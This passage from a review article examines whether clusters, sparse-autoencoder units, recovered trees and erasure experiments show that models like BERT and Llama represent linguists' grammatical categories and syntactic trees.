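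The gold labels separate cardinals such as *three* from ordinals such as *third*, but with both models, the probe grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and kept larger cardinals apart. A probe trained on the gold labels could not have revealed this, because it would have learned to separate *three* from *third*.

The dependency classes mostly followed broad patterns. Subjects, objects and other dependents of verbs tended to be grouped together. So did the words that come before a noun, such as articles, adjectives and prepositions, and the modifiers that come after it.

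BERT's hidden classes for semantic roles were about as diverse as 19 equally common classes, while PropBank's labels are equivalent to about nine. On average, 52% of the items that shared a hidden class with an Arg0 were also Arg0s, but each such class held only 17% of all Arg0s. The probe therefore split the core roles into several finer classes. This finer division probably reflects the vectors rather than the entropy term that rewards an even spread, because with the same settings the probe found only half as many effective classes as UD has for dependencies, and about as many as the gold labels have for phrases.

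PropBank's numbers mean different things with different verbs, so we would expect finer groups. But we can't tell from these scores whether the groups resemble FrameNet's roles or merely separate one set of verbs from another. PropBank's Arg2 to Arg5 also tended to share classes with modifiers of time and place, which is closer to UD's treatment of *to Mary* and *on Tuesday* than to PropBank's. Michael and colleagues note a simpler explanation, that such phrases usually follow the verb and are often prepositional phrases.

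They describe the test as having high specificity but low power, since a category may be present even if the test doesn't find it. ELMo's 0.81 for people is therefore more informative than BERT's 0.01 for languages.

The method still uses some information from the UD annotation. The UD tree determines which word pairs count as "yes". For example, in "chased the cat from the room", UD links *chased* to *room*, while SUD links *chased* to *from*. Michael and colleagues also used F1 against the gold labels to choose the strength of the entropy terms. This could favour settings that produce UD-like classes, although the modest final scores suggest it didn't help much.

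### Clustering BERT's vectors

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, objected that any supervised task, even a yes-or-no one, affects which categories a probe finds, so they clustered the model's vectors directly. They kept about 210,000 word occurrences from 250,000 sentences of news text, took their vectors from the 12-layer BERT, and divided each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters.

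Their algorithm starts with every occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. Ward's criterion selects the merger that least increases the total squared distance of the words from their clusters' centres. For clusters A and B with centres μ(A) and μ(B), the increase is

|A| · |B| / (|A| + |B|) · ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖²

where |A| is the number of words in A. Merging two single words at distance d costs d²/2. Merging two clusters of 200 words whose centres are the same distance apart costs 100d², which is 200 times as much. The algorithm therefore tends to delay merging large clusters, and stopping at 1,000 leaves an average of 210 words in each.

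A category as large as "noun" is very unlikely to appear as one cluster under these settings. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters after standard methods for picking the number gave unreliable results. They wanted to avoid many clusters of more than 1,000 words and many with fewer than five different words, so a single cluster of all the nouns would have been a fault by their standard.

A cluster counted as matching a category if at least 90% of its words belonged to it. In the last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a Penn Treebank part-of-speech tag, and 50% matched when the tags were merged into nine coarse ones. A pattern of capitalisation matched 23% of the clusters, and 3.5% consisted of words that came first in their sentences. These figures can overlap because a cluster may match several categories.

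The 30% is well above what random groups of 200 words would produce, since few of them would be 90% pure. But the threshold measures only purity, so a cluster of places in Germany counts as matching "proper noun" even though most proper nouns are in other clusters. The share would also rise with the number of clusters, reaching 100% if every word had its own, so it isn't comparable with B-cubed, which penalises such splitting. The result shows that many small regions of BERT's vectors contain mostly one part of speech, but not that parts of speech are the main divisions.

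Dalvi and colleagues also removed closed-class words, such as prepositions, determiners and auxiliaries, and words that occurred only once or more than 10 times. This saved memory, since clustering 200,000 vectors already took about 400 gigabytes. But linguists disagree most about how to attach closed-class words, and the clusters provide no evidence about them. The news text had no human annotation, so the tags came from a BERT-based classifier, and some of the measured agreement may reflect that classifier's mistakes.

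Clusters of words that shared strings of letters were most common at layer 0, which has no context, while clusters that matched parts of speech and other grammatical categories were concentrated in the middle and upper layers. This broadly agrees with the results of ordinary probes, even though no probe was trained on the labels here.

The clusters that don't match a tag are often easy to understand. Some mix several verb forms, or singular and plural nouns for food and plants. Others are finer than any tag. For example, the Penn Treebank has one tag for cardinal numbers, but two neighbouring clusters separated decimals in percentages from decimals in sums of money.

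### A higher match after training for tagging

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher match with the same clustering method and 90% threshold. In BERT's last layer, 87% of clusters matched a part-of-speech tag. The figures for two related models, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, were 83% and 86%.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on the Penn Treebank to predict its tags, so the labels had already changed the vectors before the clustering began. They therefore expected the clusters to match the tags closely, and used this match to check that their clustering worked. Their figures are not evidence that models trained only on plain text sort words by part of speech.

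Fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the difference from Dalvi and colleagues' 30%, but Yu and colleagues also used 600 clusters instead of 1,000, worked with different text and kept frequent words, taking 20 occurrences of each. Using the same procedure for both models would give a cleaner comparison. Even in the model trained on the tags, some clusters grouped words by meaning instead, such as one that contained both *Swedish* and *Sweden*.

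### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each occurrence of a word in exactly one group, but *books* is both a noun and a plural. A sparse autoencoder allows for this by describing each vector as a sum of a few components from a long list. It is a small network that researchers train to reproduce a language model's vectors, without any labels for the text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its two steps as

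f(x) = a(Wₑ x + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The encoder turns the vector x into a list f(x) of unit activations, most of which are zero. The function a removes negative values and, in some versions, keeps only the largest few. The decoder then multiplies each active unit's value by that unit's direction, a column of W_d, and adds up the results to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimises

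‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty for activity in f(x))

so it balances accurate reconstruction against using few units. (Papers usually call the units "latents".) The length of the list, called the dictionary size, is usually several times the number of values in x. Researchers choose it before training.

The hypothetical model from the section on what a successful probe shows can illustrate how the penalty affects the categories. It places *book* at (1, 1), *books* at (1, −1), *sings* at (−1, 1) and *sing* at (−1, −1). With the constants at zero, a four-unit dictionary could have one unit each for "noun", "verb", "singular" and "plural", and would reconstruct *book* as "noun" plus "singular", or (1, 0) + (0, 1). Another four-unit dictionary could have one unit for each of the four points, and would reconstruct *book* with "singular noun" alone.

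Both dictionaries reproduce every vector perfectly, but the corner dictionary has a lower penalty because it needs one active unit per word instead of two. Its units resemble the Penn Treebank's tags, while the other dictionary is more like UD, which records number separately. Here the penalty, rather than a better fit to the vectors, would lead the method to divide words as the Penn Treebank does.

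### Units that change with dictionary size

Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find what they call canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that don't break down into smaller ones. They compared eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a left-to-right language model from 2019, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. They also used two autoencoders for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B.

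Leask and colleagues inserted units from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how well it then reconstructed GPT-2's vectors. Some units made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information already there, while others improved it by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 units had a unit for *make sure* with no counterpart in the dictionary of 768. To sort the units at scale, they compared the units' directions and counted a GPT-2 unit as new if its cosine similarity to every unit in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 units were new.

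Larger dictionaries also combined features. To separate them, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 units, on the directions of 49,152 units. It described the unit for "Albert Einstein" with units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital *E*. The second autoencoder accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown is partial. Still, its units resembled those of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, which supports the view that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain.

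They conclude that no single dictionary size gives the canonical list, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. The experiments cover two fairly small models and, as the paper acknowledges, don't rule out such a list. But they mean that a statement like "the model has 34 noun features" is incomplete without naming the dictionary, just as a statement about the location of semantic roles is incomplete without naming the annotation scheme.

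The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in these values. For one part of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 units shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the units as a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

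*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring account of this instability. The features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the vectors and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. They also lay within regions that reappeared, so different runs often seem to produce different axes for the same region. This weakens the case for dismissing the units as noise, but categories still depend on the axes, since "noun" and "singular noun" in the four-word example are different directions in the same plane.

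### Sparse units and parts of speech

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with an annotation scheme. They ran an existing autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 units, on an English treebank with UD's 17 tags. For each tag, they trained a linear probe on the unit activations and ranked the units by how strongly they counted in favour of the tag. They then counted how many of the top units they needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the words with that tag.

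No tag corresponded to just one unit. At the layer Bondielli and colleagues mainly studied, coordinating conjunctions needed about four units, prepositions and postpositions 16, nouns 34 and proper nouns 60. The groups for all 17 tags together contained 498 different units, and a classifier using only those units was about as accurate as one using every unit. They warn against reading the small groups as evidence of more abstract categories. English has few coordinating conjunctions, so a handful of units that each respond to one word would be enough to identify them.

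The groups also overlapped heavily. On new text, a noun activated the noun group 95% of the time, but Bondielli and colleagues' figures imply that it also activated the groups of nearly two other tags on average. An interjection activated the groups of about nine other tags. The researchers attribute some of this overlap to annotation conventions, since the treebank tags words such as *like*, *well* and *God* as interjections in some contexts.

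This shows that UD's tags can be decoded from a small selection of units, but it is weaker evidence about latent categories than the title suggests. The autoencoder was trained without labels, but Bondielli and colleagues used the gold tags to choose the units. The same procedure would select a group of units for every tag in any other scheme that a linear probe could decode, including the Penn Treebank's 45 tags. The study therefore can't show which scheme fits the units best.

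It also leaves doubt about how much of the result depends on context. The probe on all the units was 88% accurate, the same as a probe on the model's context-free vectors, and a probe on the layer's ordinary vectors reached 92%. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays a minor role, because a control with a random tag for each word reached only 54%. But the context-free vectors depend only on the word or its first piece, so word identity must be enough for much of the 88%.

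*Projecting Assumptions (2025)* trained small Transformers on strings from an artificial grammar of English that generates every sentence from parts of speech, so these categories are certain to exist in the text. The parts of speech seemed to form clusters in the models' vectors. Yet of the kinds of autoencoder compared, only SpaDE avoided units that were active together across different parts of speech. If the design of the autoencoder matters even here, a failure to find clean categories in a model of ordinary English may be due to the autoencoder.

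Other work uses parts of speech mainly to summarise what the units do. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes units with a learned timescale, so some stay active over longer stretches of text. In its selected examples, long-lasting units follow coherent topics, while short-lived ones respond to local strings, syntax or recurring templates. To compare the units over a whole corpus, the researchers grouped words into nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, function words, punctuation and conjunctions. The division by timescale is new, but this analysis can relate it only to the word classes the researchers selected.

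### Who decides what a group means?

The chosen number of groups mainly determines how fine they are, and the clustering rule or sparsity penalty favours some shapes over others. These choices can split one noun class into 200 clusters, or produce "singular noun" in place of "noun" and "singular". They can't easily explain why percentages are grouped together but apart from sums of money, or why small cardinals are grouped with ordinals, so those results must come largely from the vectors. Label-free methods are therefore better evidence of which things are similar in a model than of how many categories it has.

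Naming the clusters brings back more of the analyst's categories. Dalvi and colleagues asked three annotators to inspect 279 of the 1,000 clusters, along with the sentences the words came from. The annotators judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful, and their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Dalvi and colleagues defined a concept as a group of words that is meaningful to people, so the 87% is the share of clusters that people could describe. They counted a cluster without a description as uninterpretable, even though they allow that BERT may have learned a relation that people can't comprehend.

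People also chose the names. The annotators started without a list, but each round added its names to the choices for the next. They ended with 174 labels, of which 152 were semantic and only one was syntactic. These counts are not enough to show that BERT's last layer is organised by meaning, because people notice a shared topic in a list of words more readily than a shared grammatical role, and removing closed-class words had taken out many of the clearest grammatical groups.

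A plausible name can also fit a cluster only approximately. Dalvi and colleagues found one cluster that contained *Moms*, *Granny*, *Aunt*, *housekeeper* and *Maid*. They called it "feminine roles" and took it as evidence of gender bias. They may be right, but "domestic roles" would fit those five words about as well.

Researchers increasingly leave the naming to language models, which are cheaper but have the same problem. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT describe what a cluster had in common with the word or sentence they wanted to explain. They withheld the tagger's or classifier's prediction because, when given it, ChatGPT explained how it fitted the cluster even if it was wrong. Leask and colleagues tested their descriptions by having a language model match units to the descriptions of the units' components. It picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.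 The descriptions therefore carry information, but the test doesn't show that they are the best ones.

An analyst's interests can also determine which units are studied. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a toolkit for exploring collections of text, includes a prompt instructing a language model to keep units for specific topics, objects or styles and reject those for generic grammar or formatting. This is sensible for studying what texts are about, but anyone who took the remaining units as representative of the model would conclude that it had hardly any grammatical features.

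Researchers can test the name they give a set of units by finding text where that name and a rival description predict different activity. Bondielli and colleagues did this for units that were active on the pronoun *I* in sentences such as "I saw the cute cat". When they put "1." in front of the sentence, the activity moved from the pronoun to the number. The units had been responding to the first position in the text, and had looked like pronoun units because the word in that position was tagged as a pronoun.

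## Do trees recovered without a treebank match linguists' trees?

Clusters and autoencoder units group words that a model treats alike, but they don't show how it combines words into phrases. The structural probe recovers whole trees, but only after training on a treebank. Other methods build a tree from a model's own vectors or answers and use the linguists' tree mainly for comparison. When the two trees differ, the model may follow another grammar, the recovered tree may reflect the task the model learned, or the method may have produced mostly noise.

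### Masking two words

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured how much each word in a sentence affects BERT's guess about every other word. BERT can process a sentence with masked (hidden) words, as it did in training. Take "It closed on Sunday". To find the effect of *Sunday* on *on*, one runs BERT on "It closed ___ Sunday" and records the vector at the blank. One then masks *Sunday* as well, runs BERT on "It closed ___ ___", and records the vector at the same position as before. The effect of word j on word i is the distance between the two vectors:

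f(i, j) = ‖h(i, with i masked) − h(i, with i and j masked)‖

A large distance means that BERT's guess depended heavily on *Sunday*. Four words give 12 such distances, one for each ordered pair. Eisner's parsing algorithm then treats f(i, j) as the score for making word j the head of word i, and finds the tree with no crossing links that has the highest total score.

This procedure doesn't train a probe, so a probe can't have learned the trees itself. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives this as the reason for using such "parameter-free" methods. But the procedure assumes that heads affect their dependents more than dependents affect their heads, and that the words form a tree. The algorithm returns a tree for any table of numbers, even one from a BERT with random weights.

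Wu and colleagues compared the trees with UD annotation on 1,000 English sentences from a parallel treebank (PUD) and on 7,422 newspaper sentences of at most 10 words. They gave every method the correct root. The table shows the percentage of words with the correct head.

| Method | Short newspaper sentences | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| Attach every word to the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
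| BERT, crossing links allowed | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| BERT, no crossing links | 58.6 | 41.7 |

BERT does far worse with random weights, so training matters. But trained BERT's lead over a rule that uses no grammatical information is modest, and on PUD it depends on forbidding crossing links. Crossing links are rare in English, so forbidding them builds a fact about the language into the method. The lead also disappears on PUD if one measures the change in the masked word's probability instead of the distance between vectors (34.1%).

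Much of the disagreement with UD is about which word in a link is the head. In "on Sunday", the method made *on* the head, as SUD would, while UD chooses *Sunday*. A tree that attaches *on* to *closed* and *Sunday* to *on* gets both heads wrong under UD. If we ignore the direction of links, the one between *on* and *Sunday* is correct. Neutral edge direction, a more lenient measure, also accepts the head of a word's UD head, so both words count as correct. On PUD, BERT scores 41.7 when direction counts, 52.1 when it is ignored, and 69.6 under neutral edge direction. The next-word rule gains much less, scoring 35.0, 39.9 and 41.2. Nearly half of BERT's apparent errors are therefore of a kind that a different choice of heads could produce, although the lenient measures also count as correct some reversals that no linguist would defend.

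To recover phrase structure, Wu and colleagues repeatedly split the sentence so that words on the same side affect each other strongly and words on opposite sides weakly. The usual baseline is a right-branching tree, which splits off one word at a time from the left, as in (She (read (the letter))). On the Penn Treebank's standard test sentences, BERT's trees had an F1 of 42.1 and right-branching trees had 39.8. BERT's trees found more of the noun phrases than right-branching trees did (45% against 25%) but fewer of the verb phrases (47% against 72%).

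Reviewers of the paper found these results underwhelming. Wu and colleagues replied that the trees aren't guaranteed to match human-designed syntax, that the scores are a lower bound on what BERT can do, and that the trees show BERT's "natural" syntax. The point about a lower bound is fair, but calling the trees a syntax needs further evidence, because f(i, j) measures any kind of dependence between words. For example, *Capitol* helps BERT guess *Hill* because the two often occur together, whatever their grammatical relation.

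### Better sentiment scores

To show that the trees were useful, Wu and colleagues used them for aspect-level sentiment analysis, the task of identifying the opinion a review expresses about one particular thing. In "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", the sentiment is negative for *fajitas* and positive for *salads*. They took an existing classifier that gives more weight to words close to the target in a dependency tree, and replaced the parser's trees with BERT's. Accuracy with BERT's trees was 75.99% on laptop reviews and 81.21% on restaurant reviews, compared with 76.08% and 80.98% with the parser's trees.

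The restaurant result is weak support for BERT's trees, because using each word's position relative to the target, without any tree, gave 81.12%. The trees had a larger lead on laptop reviews, where position gave 75.23%.

In *Does syntax matter?*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with three classifiers. They also applied perturbed masking to a RoBERTa model they had first fine-tuned on the sentiment task. These are the accuracies on laptop reviews.

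| Trees | ASGCN | PWCN | RGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word linked to its neighbour | 73.98 | 73.35 | 74.14 |
| RoBERTa before fine-tuning | 74.76 | 73.98 | 75.36 |
| Parser | 75.54 | 75.86 | 76.49 |
| RoBERTa after fine-tuning | 76.33 | 76.95 | 77.43 |

The trees from the fine-tuned model beat the parser's by about 1.1 points on average across the English datasets. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa's trees usually did worse than the parser's and only a little better than chains linking neighbouring words. The lead over the parser depends on the set-up, since RGAT's originally published results with parser trees are slightly higher than those with the fine-tuned model's trees on two of the three English datasets.

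Dai and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning changed RoBERTa's trees. In laptop reviews, the share of links that joined neighbouring words fell from 71% to 48%. In tweets, the average distance in the tree between the target and the sentiment words fell from 5.39 to 3.55 links, compared with 4.26 in the parser's trees. RoBERTa had learned which words mattered for the task, and those words were closer to the target in the new trees.

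A better score therefore shows that a tree puts words that are useful to that classifier near each other. In "great food but the service was dreadful", a tree linking *food* to *great* and *service* to *dreadful* would help even if it joined everything else at random. The score doesn't show that the tree is a better analysis of the sentence, and the same tree might be useless for finding who did what to whom.

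The score also doesn't show that RoBERTa uses the tree, because a separate classifier with fixed word vectors produced it. When Dai and colleagues gave the classifiers RoBERTa's vectors instead, adding trees didn't significantly improve the results. On laptop reviews, RoBERTa with a simple classifier and no explicit tree scored 83.78%, and versions with parser trees scored between 81.66% and 84.16%. RoBERTa's vectors may already contain the information the trees would add, as Dai and colleagues believe, or the task may need little syntax.

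### When models chose their own trees

An earlier kind of network built a sentence's vector by repeatedly combining neighbouring words or phrases in the order given by a tree. Around 2017, researchers began training such networks to produce trees that improved their performance on a task, without giving them any correct trees. These latent tree learners sometimes outperformed similar networks that used a parser's trees, which raised the hope that they had discovered a better grammar.

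Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, tested this with two models, ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN. They trained each model five times on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then used F1 to compare each run's trees with the Penn Treebank's and with those from the same model's other runs.

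| Source of trees | Task accuracy | Match with Penn Treebank | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5 | 19.0 | 49.9 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 13.2 | 92.7 |
| Similar network trained to parse | 68.1 | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| Random trees | 68.0 | 21.3 | 32.6 |
| Balanced trees | 68.2 | 21.3 | 100.0 |
| No tree (an ordinary recurrent network) | 69.1 | – | – |

Both learners' trees matched the Penn Treebank less well than random trees did. RL-SPINN was consistent mainly because it nearly always built left-branching trees, which add one word at a time. ST-Gumbel had the best accuracy, but about half of its phrases changed from run to run. If its accuracy came from finding a better grammar of English, we would expect it to find roughly the same grammar each time.

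ST-Gumbel's trees did show some regular patterns. The model joined the first two words of a sentence 77% of the time, which is correct for "The dog barked" but elsewhere produces phrases like *Kings frequently*. It usually joined *not* to the next word. Its trees were also shallow, with words on average 4.1 steps from the root, compared with 5.7 in a parser's trees. Williams and colleagues suggest that this helped because each word's information passed through fewer steps on its way to the final vector. If so, shallow trees would help in training the network whether or not their phrases meant anything.

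Transformers have since replaced these networks for nearly all language tasks. A transformer doesn't have to choose a tree, so these failures are little direct evidence about transformers. But they do show that a model can do well on a task using trees that linguists would reject, and almost as well using random trees.

### How tree-like is a transformer?

In a transformer, every word's vector can draw on every other word. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) asked how closely a tree-structured network could imitate this computation. They looked for the best-fitting tree without assuming any linguist's theory, then compared it with a linguist's tree.

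The method relies on a property of networks that build sentences from the bottom up. In such a network, the vector for *red apples* depends only on those two words, so it is the same in every sentence. Murty and colleagues therefore computed two vectors for each stretch of words, one from the full sentence and one with attention to the outside words blocked. They then looked for the binary tree T that minimises the total distance between them:

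Σ d(v(p in the sentence), v(p alone)), over all phrases p in T

As an invented example, suppose the distances for "red apples are delicious" are 0.1 for *red apples*, 0.5 for *apples are*, 0.2 for *are delicious*, 0.4 for *red apples are* and 0.3 for *apples are delicious*. Single words and the whole sentence add the same amount to every tree, so we can leave them out. The tree ((red apples) (are delicious)) has a total of 0.3, and the other four possible trees have totals of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The sentence's tree score is the difference between the average total, 0.6, and the lowest, 0.3, which is 0.3. The score is measured from the average because a model that ignored context altogether would have low totals for every tree, so its lowest total would be close to the average.

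Murty and colleagues also proved that the best tree-structured network's error is no larger than the smallest total, because a large enough tree-structured network could output exactly the "alone" vector for every phrase, and its error would equal that total. In practice, they searched for the tree greedily, choosing the best split at each step, so they may sometimes have missed the best tree.

They trained small transformers from scratch to translate artificial English sentences into logical formulas (COGS), carry out nested operations on lists (M-PCFGSET) and turn questions about US geography into database queries (GeoQuery). Seven of the eight models became more tree-like during training. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the trees recovered from the models also became more similar to the reference trees. The comparison with simple baselines is less encouraging.

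| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projection | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

The projected trees scored barely higher than right-branching trees on COGS and clearly lower on the other two datasets. Murty and colleagues describe the method as completely unsupervised, but they used the reference trees to choose the layer at which to start blocking attention and the stage of training to report here. The scores are therefore somewhat inflated.

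The trees still seem to describe something real about the models. In six of the eight, adding noise to a word changed the vectors of words in the same phrase more than those of equally distant words outside it, while phrases from random trees showed little difference. This test partly repeats the criterion that selected the trees, since both measure independence from outside words. More independent evidence comes from COGS and GeoQuery, where the tree score was a better predictor than accuracy on ordinary test examples of how well a model handled new combinations of familiar parts.

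When Murty and colleagues instead trained models to fill in masked words, as BERT's developers did, only two of five became more tree-like, and none moved closer to the reference trees. These models saw very little text, only 434 sentences for GeoQuery, so the result may not apply to BERT. Another reason for caution comes from *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), which studied models that predict the next word and proposes that hierarchical structure can appear long after scores on familiar kinds of sentences have stopped improving.

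### Word deletion by chat models

Masking words on both sides doesn't suit models that read from left to right, but researchers can reconstruct trees from such models' answers. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) told people and ChatGPT that John has a special way of speaking and would say "she had" for "She had an idea". They asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". The answer "We put together" deletes a whole phrase, *some orders*, while "We put some" deletes *orders together*, which isn't a phrase.

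Both people and ChatGPT deleted whole phrases more often than chance. On a set of matched sentences, people did so 93% of the time in English and 97% in Chinese, while ChatGPT did so 87% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave generally similar results in a broader version of the experiment. By varying the example, Liu and colleagues got different deletions from the same sentence and combined them into a tree.

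Which phrase people and ChatGPT deleted also depended on the language. After seeing an example with its object deleted, they could delete either *for the future* or just *the future* from a verb phrase. They more often deleted the larger phrase in English and the noun phrase in Chinese. A recurrent network trained only on this task needed about 50 English examples to delete whole phrases as often as ChatGPT did after one.

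The deletion experiment gives better evidence of phrase structure in a model's behaviour than a tree produced by an algorithm that can extract one from any table of numbers. But the model may delete whole phrases only because it prefers fluent answers, since what remains often sounds like a sentence. The experiment also can't settle disputes over heads, because it shows which words form a unit but not which word governs that unit.

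### Different grammar, task or noise?

Researchers should call a set of trees a model's own grammar only if similar trees appear when they retrain the model and when they change the task. The trees should also predict something about the model that the treebank's trees don't. ST-Gumbel's trees change when the model is retrained, and beyond a general tendency to be shallow, much of their structure is probably noise. RL-SPINN's trees are stable but trivial. The trees from fine-tuned RoBERTa changed with the task, so their differences from the parser's trees are largely task-specific.

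The trees from perturbed masking are harder to classify. Differences over heads, as in "on Sunday", may only be the difference between UD and SUD. But Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, compared BERT's trees with UD for English and found several major discrepancies that match nothing in linguistic theory. He questions whether human grammar is the right analogy for BERT. The discrepancies could come from a structure that linguists haven't described, but word association and the tree-building algorithm could also produce them. Wu and colleagues used a single pretrained BERT, so we can't tell from their results whether another training run would yield the same trees.

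*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) offers the best evidence that some departures from UD aren't noise. It applied structural probes to English questions in which the tested words are equally far apart in UD's trees, whether the embedded clause has a bare verb, an infinitive or a tensed verb. The predicted distances still varied with the type of clause, in a pattern that the paper derives from Chomsky's minimalist theory, in which sentences are built in stages called phases and words within a phase are more tightly bound. The experiment covers only one construction in one language, and the differences may have other causes. If the pattern holds up, these models depart from UD in a way that another human theory of grammar already describes.

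## Does the model's behaviour depend on the labelled features?

Labels, clusters and trees recovered from a model's vectors describe those vectors, but they don't show that the model's predictions depend on them. To test that, researchers have to remove or alter the information that a probe reads, let the model continue from the changed vectors, and check whether its predictions change as the category implies, which Harding's Use criterion requires. This tests the strongest of the three claims a probe might support, that the model uses the category. If the predictions only get worse in general, the change may just have damaged the vectors.

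Such experiments are still uncommon. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, only 19% of the studies used interventions.

### Erasing a label from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe to predict a label, such as the part-of-speech tag, from the final vectors of the 12-layer BERT. They then removed the directions that the probe relied on. Removing one direction w, of length 1, from a vector h gives

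h′ = h − (w · h) w

Now w · h′ is 0 for every word, so a probe can no longer use w. Other directions may still encode the label, so they trained a new probe on the changed vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the changed vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

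Removing directions can lower BERT's accuracy whatever they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions as a control. A drop in accuracy counts as evidence that BERT uses the label only if it is larger than the drop in this control. The table shows the results for hidden words, which BERT has to guess from their context, as in training. Before any removal, BERT guessed about 57% of them correctly.

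| Label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct, random directions removed | Words correct, label removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 71.2% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3% | 675 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4% | 240 | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Named entity types | 90.7% | 95 | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Phrase beginnings | 85.5% | 35 | 57.5% | 56.9% |
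| Phrase ends | 83.2% | 52 | 57.3% | 56.2% |

The best evidence that the model's behaviour depends on labelled features is for the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags. Removing them lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 24 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 2. As expected, BERT also more often predicted content words in place of function words, such as *rotate* for *and*, *say* for *of* and *final* for *a*. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards.

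The result for dependency labels is uninformative. The procedure counted 820 removed directions, but BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so it removed everything. With an empty vector, the prediction layer makes the same guess every time, whichever directions the researchers meant to remove. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, removing the dependency labels lowered its accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, and removing random directions lowered it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words, but a five-point gap after removing nearly the whole vector is weak support for that.

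Phrase boundaries are the clearest evidence that BERT can carry information its prediction layer doesn't need. With the words visible, a probe found phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Earlier layers may already have used it, since removing it from the middle layers made predictions somewhat worse in the hidden-word setting.

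Elazar and colleagues also report that a label's probe accuracy had almost no correlation with its importance for prediction (about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.87). This is weak evidence because they compared only six labels, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

The part-of-speech result also varies by type of word. BERT's accuracy on hidden determiners fell from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. Erasing only the distinction between nouns and all other words lowered overall accuracy by 1.2 points, slightly more than the 0.5 to 0.9 points lost by erasing random directions. Much of the effect could therefore come from a single division between function words and content words, so the result does not show that BERT uses all 12 tags.

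### What else does an erasure remove?

An erasure can also remove a feature that is only correlated with the label. In the hypothetical model from earlier, where *book* is at (1, 1) and *sing* is at (−1, −1), the first number separates nouns from verbs and the second separates singular from plural. Suppose the model's later layers use only the second number, and that 90% of the nouns in the text are singular and 90% of the verbs are plural. The average noun is then at (1, 0.8) and the average verb is at (−1, −0.8).

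A researcher can erase the distinction between nouns and verbs by removing the direction that runs between these averages. This moves *book* to about (−0.10, 0.12) and *sing* to (0.10, −0.12), which shrinks the second number by 88% for the most common words. The model's predictions would suffer, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses the distinction between nouns and verbs. Removing a random direction as a control wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would do far less damage in a vector with hundreds of numbers. The same could happen when the damaged feature is one that nobody has labelled.

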